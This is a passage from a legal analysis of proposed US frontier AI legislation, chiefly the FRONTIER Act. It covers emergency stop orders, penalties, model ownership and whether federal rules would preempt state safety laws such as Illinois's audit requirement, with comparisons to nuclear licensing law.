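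Some earlier proposals looked more like nuclear licensing. In September 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley published a one-page framework under which an independent federal body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To keep its licence, a company would have had to manage risks, test models before release and report incidents. The licensing body could also have audited the company. But the licence would have gone to the developer, whereas the NRC licenses each reactor. The senators left licensing out of their 2025 bill.

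In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King outlined a system in which developers would need a licence before releasing a frontier model, and the licence would determine how widely they could share it. Companies that sold or rented large amounts of computing hardware would have to vet their customers and report big purchases, much as nuclear law controls fuel as well as reactors. In December 2024, the four senators and Maggie Hassan introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department to review the most powerful models for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber dangers. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later.

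### Orders to stop

The strongest federal power in the FRONTIER Act, in section 8, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power would apply to every frontier developer, including those too small to have to register. A verifier that concluded a model posed such a risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary.

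Before serving a provisional order, the Secretary has to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent to wait. If the Secretary serves the order on March 1, the developer has until March 11 to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has to decide within thirty days of the request. The order lapses on April 15 or a week after the hearing decision, whichever comes first. To keep the restrictions in place, the Secretary has to issue a final order, supported by written findings, before the provisional order lapses. A final order issued on April 15 would last until July 14, and the Secretary could renew it only with new findings.

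Courts could not review a provisional order on its own, except on constitutional grounds. A developer could challenge a final order only in the federal district court in Washington, which could set it aside if it was unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion. At the earlier hearing, the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order, whereas in reactor licensing the company bears the burden of proof.

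The power may be broader than the word "imminent" suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is itself only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. Under a literal reading, the Secretary might have to show only that the risk existed now, not that a disaster was about to happen. A court might reject that reading because it would leave "imminent" with almost no meaning. But the bill has a separate procedure for dangers too imminent to allow notice, so less urgent dangers can evidently justify an order too.

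An order would also cover fine-tuned versions of the model and, unless the Secretary decided otherwise, later models trained substantially on its outputs. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knew about the order and acted together with them. It would not obviously bind a stranger who had already downloaded the model's weights, so it might do little to contain the danger if the developer had published them. The Commission, by contrast, can recover nuclear fuel from a licensee that loses its licence.

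Section 8 would also take power away from other federal officials. It would be the only way for any of them, "including the President", to restrict a frontier developer's model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Other laws would not authorise such a restriction unless they expressly referred to section 8, and a developer could sue to block any attempt to impose one another way. Officials could still restrict models for other reasons.

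That could conflict with Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act. His bill would require companies to maintain the technical ability to shut down their AI systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown when a system caused certain catastrophic incidents. If Congress passed both bills as described, it would need to specify how the two powers interact.

### Fines and prosecution

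The FRONTIER Act sets different penalties for different violations:

- $10,000 a day for a large developer that has no current registration, files false information or pays its fee late;
- up to $1 million per violation for each day a developer breaks the disclosure, audit and reporting rules in section 4 or most of the verification rules in section 5;
- up to $10 million per violation for each day a person defies an emergency order, and up to ten years in prison if the violation is wilful.

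The smallest company in the top tier would have spent $10 billion on AI over three years, or about $9.1 million a day. The registration fine would be about 0.1 percent of that daily amount, so it would hardly influence such a company's decisions. A $1 million daily fine would be about 11 percent, and the fine for defying an emergency order would exceed the company's daily AI spending. Over thirty days, a single violation of an emergency order could cost $300 million, compared with about $11.2 million for a violation at a nuclear plant.

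Only people who wilfully violate an emergency order, or cause someone else to, could be imprisoned. The maximum term is ten years, the same as for wilfully building a reactor without a licence. But an AI developer would not commit a crime by starting without permission, only by continuing after the government had told it to stop.

Unlike the NRC, the Commerce Department could not impose these fines itself. The Attorney General would have to sue. For violations of sections 4 and 5, a state attorney general who had opted in to the system could sue instead, but a federal suit over the same violations would put the state's suit on hold. Only the Attorney General could enforce an emergency order. Even so, states would have a larger role than under the Atomic Energy Act, which does not let them sue over violations.

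The bill would require very large developers to show the Under Secretary their unredacted assessment reports on request, but oddly, it does not list refusal among the violations that carry a fine. The government could get a court order against a company that refused, but apparently could not fine it.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would impose a penalty of at least $1 million a day for failing to take part in the evaluation programme or for releasing a model without doing so. Khanna's planned bill would make it a crime for company employees to deploy unauthorised systems or disable technical safeguards. Other bills would rely more on lawsuits. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act and Trahan's CLAIM Act would both let people sue over hacking by AI agents, according to Crowell & Moring.

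### Who would own the models

The FRONTIER Act would not give the federal government any claim to chips, computing power or model weights. It uses computing power only to decide which models to regulate. It also assumes that private companies own the models, since a developer would have to update its registration when it transfers ownership of one. Even under an emergency order, the government could restrict a model but not take it over, whereas the NRC can take possession of a reactor after revoking its licence.

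The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would not give the government title either, though the Energy Department could demand copies of model weights. The department would also have to develop options for controlling superintelligence, including "potential nationalization". These options would be advisory, and Congress would have to pass another law to act on them. Crowell & Moring's summaries of the Sanders-Casar, Lieu and Warner proposals mention no federal ownership. No current proposal therefore seems to have an equivalent of the old section 52, which made all reactor fuel federal property until 1964.

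### The proposals beside the Atomic Energy Act

The table compares the main current proposals with the Atomic Energy Act. A dash means the bill's text, or the law firm's summary of it, describes no such power.

| Law or proposal | Registration and disclosure | Evaluation | Permission first | Orders to stop | Highest daily civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act (law since 1954) | Detailed application, then records and reports | Federal staff | Needed to build and operate a reactor and to hold fuel | The NRC can suspend or revoke a licence, or take over a plant | $372,240 per violation |
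| FRONTIER Act (House bill, July 2026) | Company registration, safety frameworks, model and incident reports | Private auditors, some with federal licences | None, but large developers must register | The Commerce Secretary can issue temporary, renewable orders | $10 million per violation |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Senate bill, September 2025) | Code, data and weights on request | Energy Department | Developers must take part in testing before release | — | At least $1 million |
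| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (House and Senate bills, September 2026) | — | — | Superintelligence banned; advanced development paused until an agency exists | — | — |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu plans to pursue it in the next Congress) | — | — | — | The Homeland Security Secretary can order a shutdown after certain incidents | — |
| Warner's SAFE AI Act (proposed July 2026) | — | Process led by the standards institute | — | — | — |

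### What happens in January 2027

None of these AI proposals is law. By mid-November the FRONTIER Act had 11 cosponsors. The 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not enacted lapses then. Sponsors would have to reintroduce their bills under new numbers in the 120th Congress.

Trahan is already revising the bill. On November 19, 2026, she released a summary of an updated version and promised that the full text would follow, according to her press release on Targeted News Service. The main reported change would let states keep rules that protect the public more than the federal ones do, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the text by November 29, so the July version remains the best guide to the bill's federal powers, though the revision may change those too.

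The new Congress will also have other drafts to consider, including a Senate draft reported in September 2026 and a bill that the AI developer Anthropic drafted in October. Democrats will have majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Those majorities may help proposals for stronger federal powers, but any bill would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. Crowell & Moring thought Congress could restrict exports of AI chips sooner, before the current session ended. Those restrictions would control where the hardware goes but not what American developers do with it.

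## Whether those AI powers would displace state safety laws

The Atomic Energy Act has no clause overriding state safety law. The FRONTIER Act does have a section on state law, and a court would read that section first. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing their own disclosure, audit and incident-reporting duties on AI developers. The section doesn't mention the rest of AI safety, and a judge would probably not infer from the bill's other powers that Congress had occupied the whole field.

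### Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act

Section 9(b) of the U.S. House of Representatives bill would forbid states, cities and counties to "adopt or enforce" any requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas:

- **Risk transparency:** what a developer tells anyone about its handling of catastrophic risks, its tests for them, or a model's relevant capabilities.
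- **Outside auditing and verification:** assessment of a developer's work on catastrophic risks by anyone else, including requirements to obtain a certificate, registration or other approval, or to give outsiders access to models and code.
- **Incident reporting:** reports to any government body about events such as the theft of model weights or loss of control of a model.

According to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the section limits preemption to the functions "the Act occupies". The summary names three state laws as targets: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. All three regulate the developers of the most capable models. Unlike California's law, Illinois's requires a yearly independent audit.

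Section 9(c) would preserve four kinds of state law. States could still apply general laws that do not target AI developers, protect minors from harmful uses of AI, and decide how their own agencies buy and use it. They could also regulate the businesses and people who use or deploy AI, as long as those rules imposed no duties on developers about how to build, test or release models. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year freeze on state and local AI rules, and Hung (2026) asks what would happen to a Portland ordinance under it. Section 9 would also bind cities, but would mostly leave them free to restrict how people use AI.

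Section 9 would displace only part of Utah's failed HB 286. The bill would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents to a state office within 15 days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Section 9 would bar both requirements. The clause on minors would probably save the bill's requirement for a child protection plan for popular chatbots. The bill would also have given whistleblowers a right to sue, which falls outside all three barred areas.

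The federal bill has no whistleblower protections, which makes state protections more important. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that employees would have no channel for reporting violations. California's SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers, and that protection should survive under the text of section 9.

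The word "new" is the clause's weakest point, because the bill does not define it. If "new" means obligations that a state creates after Congress passes the Act, the existing laws in California, New York and Illinois would survive. If it means obligations that go beyond the federal ones, a state could keep a requirement that duplicates a federal one but not a stricter version. The sponsors' summary supports reading the clause to cover all three laws, but a judge who looks only at the text, as Justice Gorsuch did in *Virginia Uranium*, would have to explain why Congress included the word "new".

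The clause is also unclear about which companies it protects. The federal duties apply to frontier developers, but the bar on state law protects anyone who "builds, designs, codes, produces, trains, or owns" an AI model. The difference may be small for disclosure and audits, because those areas concern catastrophic risks, which the bill defines as risks from frontier models. Incident reporting is not limited to frontier models, so a state might be unable to make a small company report the theft of its medical model's weights, even though no federal rule required it to.

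Section 9 does not cover everything a state might want to do about dangerous models. A state law against releasing a model that gives users substantial help in making a bioweapon, for example, would require no disclosure, audit or report, so Section 9 would not plainly displace it. But the state would have trouble enforcing that law, since it could not order outside tests or demand the developer's own results. Section 9 would probably displace a state licensing system, because its clause on auditing mentions approvals required before a model's release.

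### From a three-year freeze to a federal floor

An earlier version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), was broader but would have barred state laws for only three years. Obernolte and Trahan released this discussion draft in June. Under its section headed "Federalization of State laws regulating artificial intelligence model development", states could not "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" such laws, according to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) explains that states would have kept their general laws and their authority over activities at or after a model's deployment.

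The draft would have covered more than catastrophic risk. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that a document from Trahan's office listed California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, among the laws the draft would displace. The July bill would probably not displace AB 2013, because section 9 bars disclosure rules only where they relate to catastrophic risks.

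Accounts conflicted on whether the June draft would displace Illinois's law, SB 315. The document from Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, but the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that it would not override SB 315. The section's heading and the words "continue in effect" support the first account.

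Critics objected to the freeze and to how companies might use it in court. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told the Washington Examiner that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". In a June letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states predicted that the technology industry would "weaponize" the provision against state laws, Broadband Breakfast reported. That is plausible because companies would have had good reason to argue that a rule about using a model was really a rule about developing it.

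Such clauses have been hard to pass in Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill, and an attempt to add preemption to the annual defence bill also failed. Jung (2026) argued in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that overriding state AI laws would take a bipartisan bargain, even with all three branches of the federal government involved.

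The July bill made the bar permanent but confined it to three areas. It also dropped the phrase "continue in effect" and added the word "new". Illinois could cite those changes as evidence that existing laws were meant to survive, although courts give little weight to a draft that nobody formally introduced.

Trahan's revision would change the clause again. Her November summary calls for "floor preemption", which would displace weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may proceed without him. Until she releases the text, nobody can say how a court would decide which state laws are "more protective".

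State and federal limits are easier to compare under the Clean Air Act, because a judge can tell that a limit of one unit of radioactive gas is stricter than a limit of ten. Some AI rules are just as easy to rank. California gives developers 15 days to report most critical incidents, while New York and the July bill both give them 72 hours. If the July bill's deadline were a federal minimum standard, it would displace California's longer deadline but not New York's. As introduced, section 9 could displace both, subject to the argument about "new".

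Audits are harder to rank. A state might require auditors to review more of a company's work, while the federal government has stricter rules on their independence. The revised bill would need to specify whether the two systems are compared as a whole or one requirement at a time, and whether a federal official or a judge makes the comparison.

### Can a court still infer more?

An express preemption clause does not stop a court from finding implied preemption. In *Freightliner Corp. v. Myrick* (1995), people injured in collisions with trucks sued the manufacturers for not fitting anti-lock brakes. They argued that courts could not find implied preemption where Congress had written an express clause. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, holding that such a clause supports an inference against implied preemption but does not rule it out. It still found no implied preemption, because the federal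 government had no brake standard in force for the lawsuits to contradict.

The Court went further in *Geier v. American Honda Motor Co.* (2000), a suit over a car without an airbag. Congress had included a savings clause preserving liability under state common law, but the Court still found that the suit conflicted with federal law. Federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several restraint systems, and a jury verdict requiring airbags would have removed that choice. A savings clause therefore does not protect a state law that obstructs a federal policy.

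A clause like section 9 makes field preemption harder to infer. Congress would have listed three areas and then described what states may still do alongside them. It would have had no reason to list any areas if it had already occupied all of frontier AI safety. The sponsors' summary also refers to particular "governance functions", which are much narrower than the Supreme Court's "entire field of nuclear safety concerns".

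The section on emergency orders supports the same conclusion. Its exclusivity clause binds only federal officials, so the drafters evidently knew how to make a power exclusive and did not apply that language to the states. A conflict could still arise if the Secretary of Commerce decided that the danger from a model had passed and allowed it back on the market, but a state banned it on the same evidence.

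The savings clauses give the states limited protection. Section 9(c) begins with "Nothing in this section", much as section 274(k) of the Atomic Energy Act does, so it protects state laws from section 9 but not necessarily from the rest of the bill. A state rule on chatbots and minors could survive section 9 and still fail if it made developers break an emergency order.

Federal agencies have meanwhile tried to limit state AI laws without a new statute. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". According to Broadband Breakfast, the Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that the agency has no authority to preempt state law. The agency's wording describes conflict preemption, so even if a court accepted it, the statement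 would not show that the federal government had occupied a field. Colorado had replaced its law in May, before any court ruled on challenges from the AI company xAI and the Justice Department.

### The best case for an occupied field

The case for field preemption would be stronger if Congress passed a statute that required a federal agency to approve each frontier model before its release, after finding the risk acceptable, and that did not mention state law. The following analysis extends the nuclear decisions to such a statute, and goes well beyond what the FRONTIER Act's sponsors claim for their bill.

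Prior approval would be the power most likely to displace state safety laws. Developers could not release a model until federal experts had reviewed its dangers and accepted the remaining risk. A state that demanded a lower risk of bioweapon assistance would be reconsidering a risk the agency had already accepted. Registration would not create this conflict, because recording a company's name and owners involves no decision about its models.

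The agency might also have to weigh a model's dangers against its benefits, as private verifiers would under the FRONTIER Act. It could then approve a risky model because the model was very useful for medical research, while a state that considered only the risk could refuse it. The Eighth Circuit worried that Minnesota's discharge limits would create the same kind of conflict.

AI developers can also argue that a state cannot keep the effects of its rules within its borders. Companies usually train a model once and offer it nationwide, so an Illinois rule on training may change what people use in Texas. This argument resembles the Atomic Energy Commission's claim that nobody could regulate a reactor's discharges separately from its design. The developers' argument is weaker for rules on release, because a company can often withhold a service from one state. It cannot do so reliably, however,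 once it has published the model's weights.

Industry and the White House have argued more broadly for uniform rules. In November 2025, President Trump called for "one Federal Standard" to replace a "patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes", as Jung recounts. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, estimates that preemption would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035. This includes about $561 billion in extra tax revenue, which the association attributes to faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure rests on the association's own assumptions. An estimate of what Congress could gain from preempting state laws is also little evidence of whether it has done so.

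The other main argument for the federal side is national security. The models at issue might help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon, and a state-ordered audit could give more people access to weights that foreign governments want to steal. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Congress had occupied the field of registering foreign nationals, a subject closely tied to foreign relations, and that even state rules with the same aim as federal ones were invalid. A court could treat access to weapons-related AI similarly.

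That argument would be stronger if Congress kept the information within the federal government. The FRONTIER Act would instead share it with private auditors and state attorneys general, which suggests that Congress would see a role for outsiders even in matters of national security.

### The best case against it

In nuclear law, courts started from a federal monopoly and asked what authority Congress had given the states. Private companies built today's AI models without federal permission, so a court would be more likely to presume that states keep their authority over AI unless Congress took it away. This is an inference from the nuclear cases, and developers could reply that states have no long tradition of regulating AI either. But protecting people from dangerous products is an old state power, and a product's novelty does not by itself make that power federal.

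States also wrote frontier AI laws before Congress did. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the June draft came after the Illinois legislature passed its frontier safety bill. According to Hendrix, lawyers at DLA Piper thought the draft's provisions drew on the California, New York and Illinois laws. In nuclear law, by contrast, Minnesota tried to add its own limits to a federal system that had existed for years. If Congress borrowed from state AI laws and did not expressly override them, a court could reasonably conclude that it expected them to remain in force.

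Congress's recent votes would make it even harder to read a statute's silence as preemption. Members have fought repeatedly over express preemption clauses, so they know that state AI laws exist and how to override them. In the California moratorium case, the Supreme Court gave some weight to the House's removal of language that would have overridden the state. A court could similarly infer from a silent AI statute that supporters of preemption lacked the votes. The 99-to-1 vote would be weaker evidence on its own, since it concerned a much broader freeze on state AI laws and was taken by an earlier Congress.

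None of the current AI bills described so far contains an equivalent of section 274 of the Atomic Energy Act, on which courts based much of their reasoning for exclusive federal control. An AI licensing statute without a procedure for ceding authority to the states would look more like drug law, under which federal approval of a drug did not block a state lawsuit over its warnings.

The definitions would also leave gaps states could fill. Under the FRONTIER Act, a model trained with 90 percent of the threshold computing power would fall outside the federal duties, however capable it was. *Virginia Uranium* suggests courts should hesitate to include an activity in a federal field when Congress has left that activity unregulated. That reasoning protects state rules on smaller models better than it protects SB 315, which targets the developers Congress would regulate.

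The argument that the AI bills would not occupy the field is stronger overall. Prior approval would give a court a reason to find preemption, but it was only part of the reasoning in the nuclear cases. Much of the rest was based on the federal monopoly and section 274, and neither has a counterpart in the AI bills.

### Illinois's audits under three federal statutes

Suppose SB 315 is in force and a developer in the FRONTIER Act's top tier has hired an independent auditor for its yearly review in Illinois. If the President then signs a federal AI law on July 1, 2027, what happens to the Illinois audit depends on which law he signs.

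If the president signs the FRONTIER Act as introduced, the developer will probably be able to stop the Illinois audit. The Act's savings clauses cover general laws and laws on deployers, minors or state purchasing. None of them protects SB 315, which imposes a duty on AI developers and concerns outside auditing. Illinois would have to rely on the word "new", arguing that its law is not new because it passed before Congress acted. Illinois would probably lose, because the sponsors' summary names SB 315 as a target, but a textualist judge could accept its argument. The state could not count on the presumption against preemption, which the Supreme Court declined to apply to a statute with an express preemption clause in *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016).

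The developer might then go a year without any required audit. Section 9 has no delayed start date, so it would take effect on July 1, 2027. The federal duty to hire a compliance auditor each year would not begin until July 1, 2028, and the duty to hire a licensed verifier could begin even later. Congress could close the gap by letting state audits continue until the federal ones start.

Illinois would have a much better chance of keeping its audit requirement under a revised bill that set a federal floor. If the state's auditors had to test everything that federal auditors tested and more, its requirement would be more protective and would stand. The developer might be able to hire one firm to satisfy both governments. If Illinois accepted auditors with financial ties to the company and federal law did not, federal law would override the state's weaker independence rule. A court might then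 have to decide whether the rest of the Illinois requirement could stand without that rule.

The third possibility is the imagined licensing statute, which has no provision on state law. The developer would have to argue that Congress had occupied the field of frontier AI safety by requiring federal approval. Illinois could answer that it was collecting an independent opinion and leaving the agency to decide whether the model could go on sale. Illinois would probably win, because the statute would have neither a federal monopoly behind it nor a procedure for ceding power to the states. But this is the least certain of the three answers, because an audit aimed at catastrophic risk covers the same hazard as the federal licence. If a court did find that Congress had occupied the field, Illinois could not save its audit by showing that the company could obey both laws.

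### Which features would change the answer

Each example in the table changes one feature of the imagined licensing statute. The results are predictions based on the preemption cases, and no court has ruled on a statute like this for AI.

| Change to the imagined statute | Illinois's audit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agency may hand safety powers to states by agreement | Probably falls, unless Illinois has an agreement | States would not need an agreement for a power they already had |
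| A clause preserves state laws "for purposes other than catastrophic risk" | Closer, but probably stands | The wording implies that catastrophic risk is federal, but bans nothing itself |
| The government had run every AI laboratory until the statute passed | Closer, and hard to predict | Illinois would lose the argument that it was keeping an existing power |
| The government owns all model weights | Probably stands | Ownership alone does not show who may regulate safety |
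| Nobody may see weights or test results without federal clearance | Falls to the extent that the auditor needs them | The developer could not obey both laws |
| The agency formally decides that companies should face no compulsory yearly audits | Probably falls | Illinois would be requiring what the agency had rejected |
| Companies register but need no approval | Stands more clearly | No federal official has judged the model's risk |
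| State attorneys general may enforce the federal law | Stands more clearly | Congress has given states a part in the same subject |
| Every AI model needs a licence, whatever its size | Probably stands | Illinois already targets models inside the system; state rules on smaller models would become more vulnerable |

The agreement procedure would do the most to create an occupied field, because courts could read it, as they read section 274, to mean that states cannot regulate without an agreement. They could read it this way even though it could look like a concession to the states, since it would let them take over federal work. Legislators who wanted federal and state regulation to coexist would need to add a sentence saying that states could keep regulating without an agreement.

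A federal secrecy rule or a formal federal decision against audits could override Illinois's audit requirement even if federal law did not occupy the whole field of AI safety. Each would conflict only with that requirement, so the state could still regulate other aspects of AI safety. If the agency lifted its secrecy rule, Illinois could require the audits again, whereas under field preemption it would need permission from Congress.

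The Illinois requirement would also be more vulnerable if the state could order a company to withdraw any model that failed its audit, even one the federal agency had approved. Illinois would then be overruling the agency's decision. The state could still argue that its order contradicts no federal command, because a federal licence permits a company to sell a model but does not require it to. But the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from California in 1983 and upheld California's moratorium only on economic grounds. Illinois would be acting on safety grounds, so its order would be much more likely to be struck down.
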